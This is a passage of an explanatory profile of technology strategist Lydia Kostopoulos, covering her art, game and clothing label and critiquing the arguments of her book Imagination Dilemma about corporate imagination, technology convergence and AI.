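The website showed that somebody was trying to build the business, but not that there would be much demand. The packaging company would still need to estimate how many such flights there will be and decide whether they need a different box. For instance, a lighter box is worth more on a small electric aircraft than on a truck. Kostopoulos also suggested that packaging could help with loneliness. She said the discussion had reminded the staff how the company helps society, but she didn't mention any product that resulted from it.

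She teaches what she calls "convergence literacy", an understanding of how technologies combine to create something new. She also wants executives to grasp exponential growth, and compares thirty ordinary steps with thirty exponential ones, which would take a walker around the world 26 times. That figure is correct if the first step is one meter long and each later step doubles the length of the one before.

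But after 25 of those steps, the walker has covered only about 33,500 kilometers, which is less than one trip around the world. Nearly all the distance comes in the last five steps. This supports her warning that people underestimate exponential change, but it also shows how much a forecast depends on when the doubling stops. A planner who expects 30 doublings and gets 25 will overestimate the total by a factor of 32.

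### Art, a game and a clothing label

Kostopoulos has also tried to reach the public through her art series #ArtAboutAI, which is meant to make AI easier to understand so that citizens can debate it, according to AI Artists' *Lydia Kostopoulos*. She chose art because she felt that it could cross barriers of language and culture. The profile describes her work as a "human gaze" that complements the "algorithmic gaze" of art made by AI. A picture can show what it feels like to walk past a camera that recognizes faces, but citizens deciding whether the police should use that camera would also need to know how often it identifies the wrong person.

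Her game, Sapien 2.0, is about the relationship between humans and machines. The World Economic Forum describes it as multilingual and "reflective" but doesn't explain the rules. "Reflective" suggests that players discuss questions rather than compete for points. For example, they might discuss whether they would let a machine choose a parent's medical treatment if it made fewer mistakes than the doctor. Champions Speakers Agency says she founded Sapien21 in 2018, which was probably the venture behind the game.

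According to the same agency, in 2019 she founded Empowering Workwear by Lydia, a small label that uses clothes to tell stories about technology and national security. She has also made jewelry, according to Technocracy. The agency also says she is interested in human performance and is a curator at the Nof1 Project, whose name probably comes from "n of 1", researchers' term for a trial with a single participant.

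### The argument of *Imagination Dilemma*

In *Imagination Dilemma*, Kostopoulos (2024) starts from the claim that "when technology can do everything for you, what is left is imagination", and calls imagination the competitive advantage. She holds the copyright to the text and the audio recording, so she may have published the book herself.

The title refers to Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which argued that successful companies often fail because of the habits that made them successful. They listen to their best customers and ignore a cheap, inferior product until it improves enough to replace theirs. Kostopoulos told Cyber Crime Junkies that she was looking at the same problem from a different perspective. She thinks these companies fail because they can't imagine a different market or a different version of themselves. She decided to write the book after meeting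 people who refused to accept that new technology was coming.

She divides imagination into four "facets": identity, convergence, humanity and dreams. Identity is how an organization defines its business, and convergence is combining technologies. AAE Speakers describes humanity as understanding people's psychological needs, and dreams as bold visions that motivate a team.

Her main example of identity is Kodak. She said the company saw its business as film and printed photographs, so it watched only that market. If it had seen its business as "memory preservation", she said, it would have looked at every way people might want to keep their memories. She included digital collectibles and even companies that preserve brains in the hope of uploading them one day. The marketing scholar Theodore Levitt made a similar argument in 1960, when he said railroads had declined because they saw their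 business as railroads rather than transportation.

Kodak's history only partly fits this account. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975, and the company bought a photo-sharing website in 2001, so some people at Kodak had clearly imagined the future. But customers paid Kodak for every roll of film and every print, and digital photographs brought in far less. Its rival Fujifilm survived partly by using its knowledge of film chemistry to make skin creams and parts for flat screens. That took imagination, but Fujifilm found these products by asking what it knew how to make, and thinking in terms of "memory preservation" would never have led it to skin cream.

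Kostopoulos also criticized luxury sports car makers that had once vowed never to go electric. She said they should have seen themselves as makers of cars with cutting-edge technology. Yet in September 2025 Porsche delayed some electric models and extended its use of combustion engines because demand was weaker than it had expected. Companies may reject a new technology because they lack imagination or because they know their customers don't want it.

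Her example of convergence is the chipmaker Nvidia. She says it bet on graphics chips in the early 2010s because it knew AI was coming, and gave up on phone chips. It later moved into chips for humanoid robots and software for "digital twins", virtual copies of physical things such as factories. But it is easy to identify an imaginative company after it has succeeded. Nvidia had also imagined a future in phones and bought a maker of phone modems in 2011, but that bet failed. A fair test of her argument would also count the companies that had bold visions and went bankrupt.

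### The technology butterfly effect

Kostopoulos uses the term "technology butterfly effect" for the unexpected results of combining technologies. One of her examples, in AAE Speakers' description of a talk based on the book, is ride-sharing. A company needs both GPS, to locate phones, and mobile internet, to receive their positions, before it can match a passenger with the nearest free driver.

The effects spread well beyond the phone, in ways an engineer working on GPS in the 1980s would hardly have predicted. In New York, the permit needed to run a yellow cab sold for more than $1 million in 2014, but within a few years some sold for less than $200,000. The drop ruined drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy a permit.

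In her talk, Kostopoulos promises to teach people to anticipate such outcomes. One of her tools is "second-order thinking", which means asking what the first result will cause. Another is the "6Ds", a framework from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis for the stages of exponential growth. In the second stage, "deceptive", a technology is doubling but its growth is still too small for most people to notice, as with the walker's first 25 steps.

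The name she chose suggests a limit to her tools. In the study of weather, the butterfly effect means that a tiny disturbance can grow until it changes the weather weeks later, so nobody can forecast that far ahead. Her tools can help a company list what might happen and prepare for several possibilities, but they are much less likely to show which one will come true.

### Can AI supply the imagination?

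AI systems now produce original research, including solutions to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Finding such solutions takes imagination in any ordinary sense of the word. If technology can do everything, it can do this too, and the book's opening claim needs a better defense.

In 2024 Kostopoulos told Cyber Crime Junkies that if she had to pick one thing people have and machines lack, it would be curiosity. She also gave examples of work that would still need a person. She said someone who designs a house with AI should talk to an architect, who will ask whether the owner likes morning sun in the bedroom. Her own house painter had told her which undercoat a glossy door would need. She told a design agency worried about ChatGPT that its real business was "cultural fluency and effective communication", and that AI would help it make ads faster.

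The first two examples are less convincing now, because they depend more on expert knowledge than imagination, and a current AI system can ask about the morning sun or recommend an undercoat from a photograph of the door. The design agency is a harder case, because success there depends on how an audience will react. Nobody can check an advertising campaign before it runs the way a computer can check a mathematical proof, so AI's success in mathematics doesn't prove that it can judge an audience. But people have the same limitation, so this is no reason to assume that they will remain better than AI at judging audiences.

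There is also an economic problem. If every packaging company can ask the same AI for a hundred new uses for a box, having ideas won't give any of them an advantage over its rivals. The advantage will go to the company with the right factory, the money to test the ideas, or customers who already trust it.

Her question about what business a company is in holds up better. An AI could suggest "memory preservation" to Kodak, but the owners would still have to decide whether they wanted to run that kind of company. The decision would be theirs because they own the company, whether or not they have more imagination than the AI.

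On jobs, she argued that technology has usually created more work, and that calculators did not get rid of mathematicians. That is true, but offices once employed many people to do arithmetic by hand, and those jobs disappeared. She accepted that AI would make some jobs less necessary and said that employers should think about what happens to their staff. She mentioned the objection that "this time it's different" but set it aside. She has no known reply to the newer problem of AI that does original research.

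### Present affiliations

The newest dated pages, both from 2025, list Kostopoulos as the founder of Abundance Studio. The AAE Speakers profile, updated on June 27, is better evidence than the Social-Engineer Podcast episode released on September 29, which replayed an interview from March 10. IMPACT Women in Leadership Podcast's *Navigating Disruption and Leadership with Dr. Lydia Kostopoulos*, which is undated but calls her book newly released, gives her title as "Systems Strategist".

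She also promotes the book through a webinar series and a YouTube channel. In 2024 she volunteered on the board of the Valkyrie Project, a nonprofit that trains and supports women in the military. It is unclear whether she still holds that position or her advisory roles in technology ethics.
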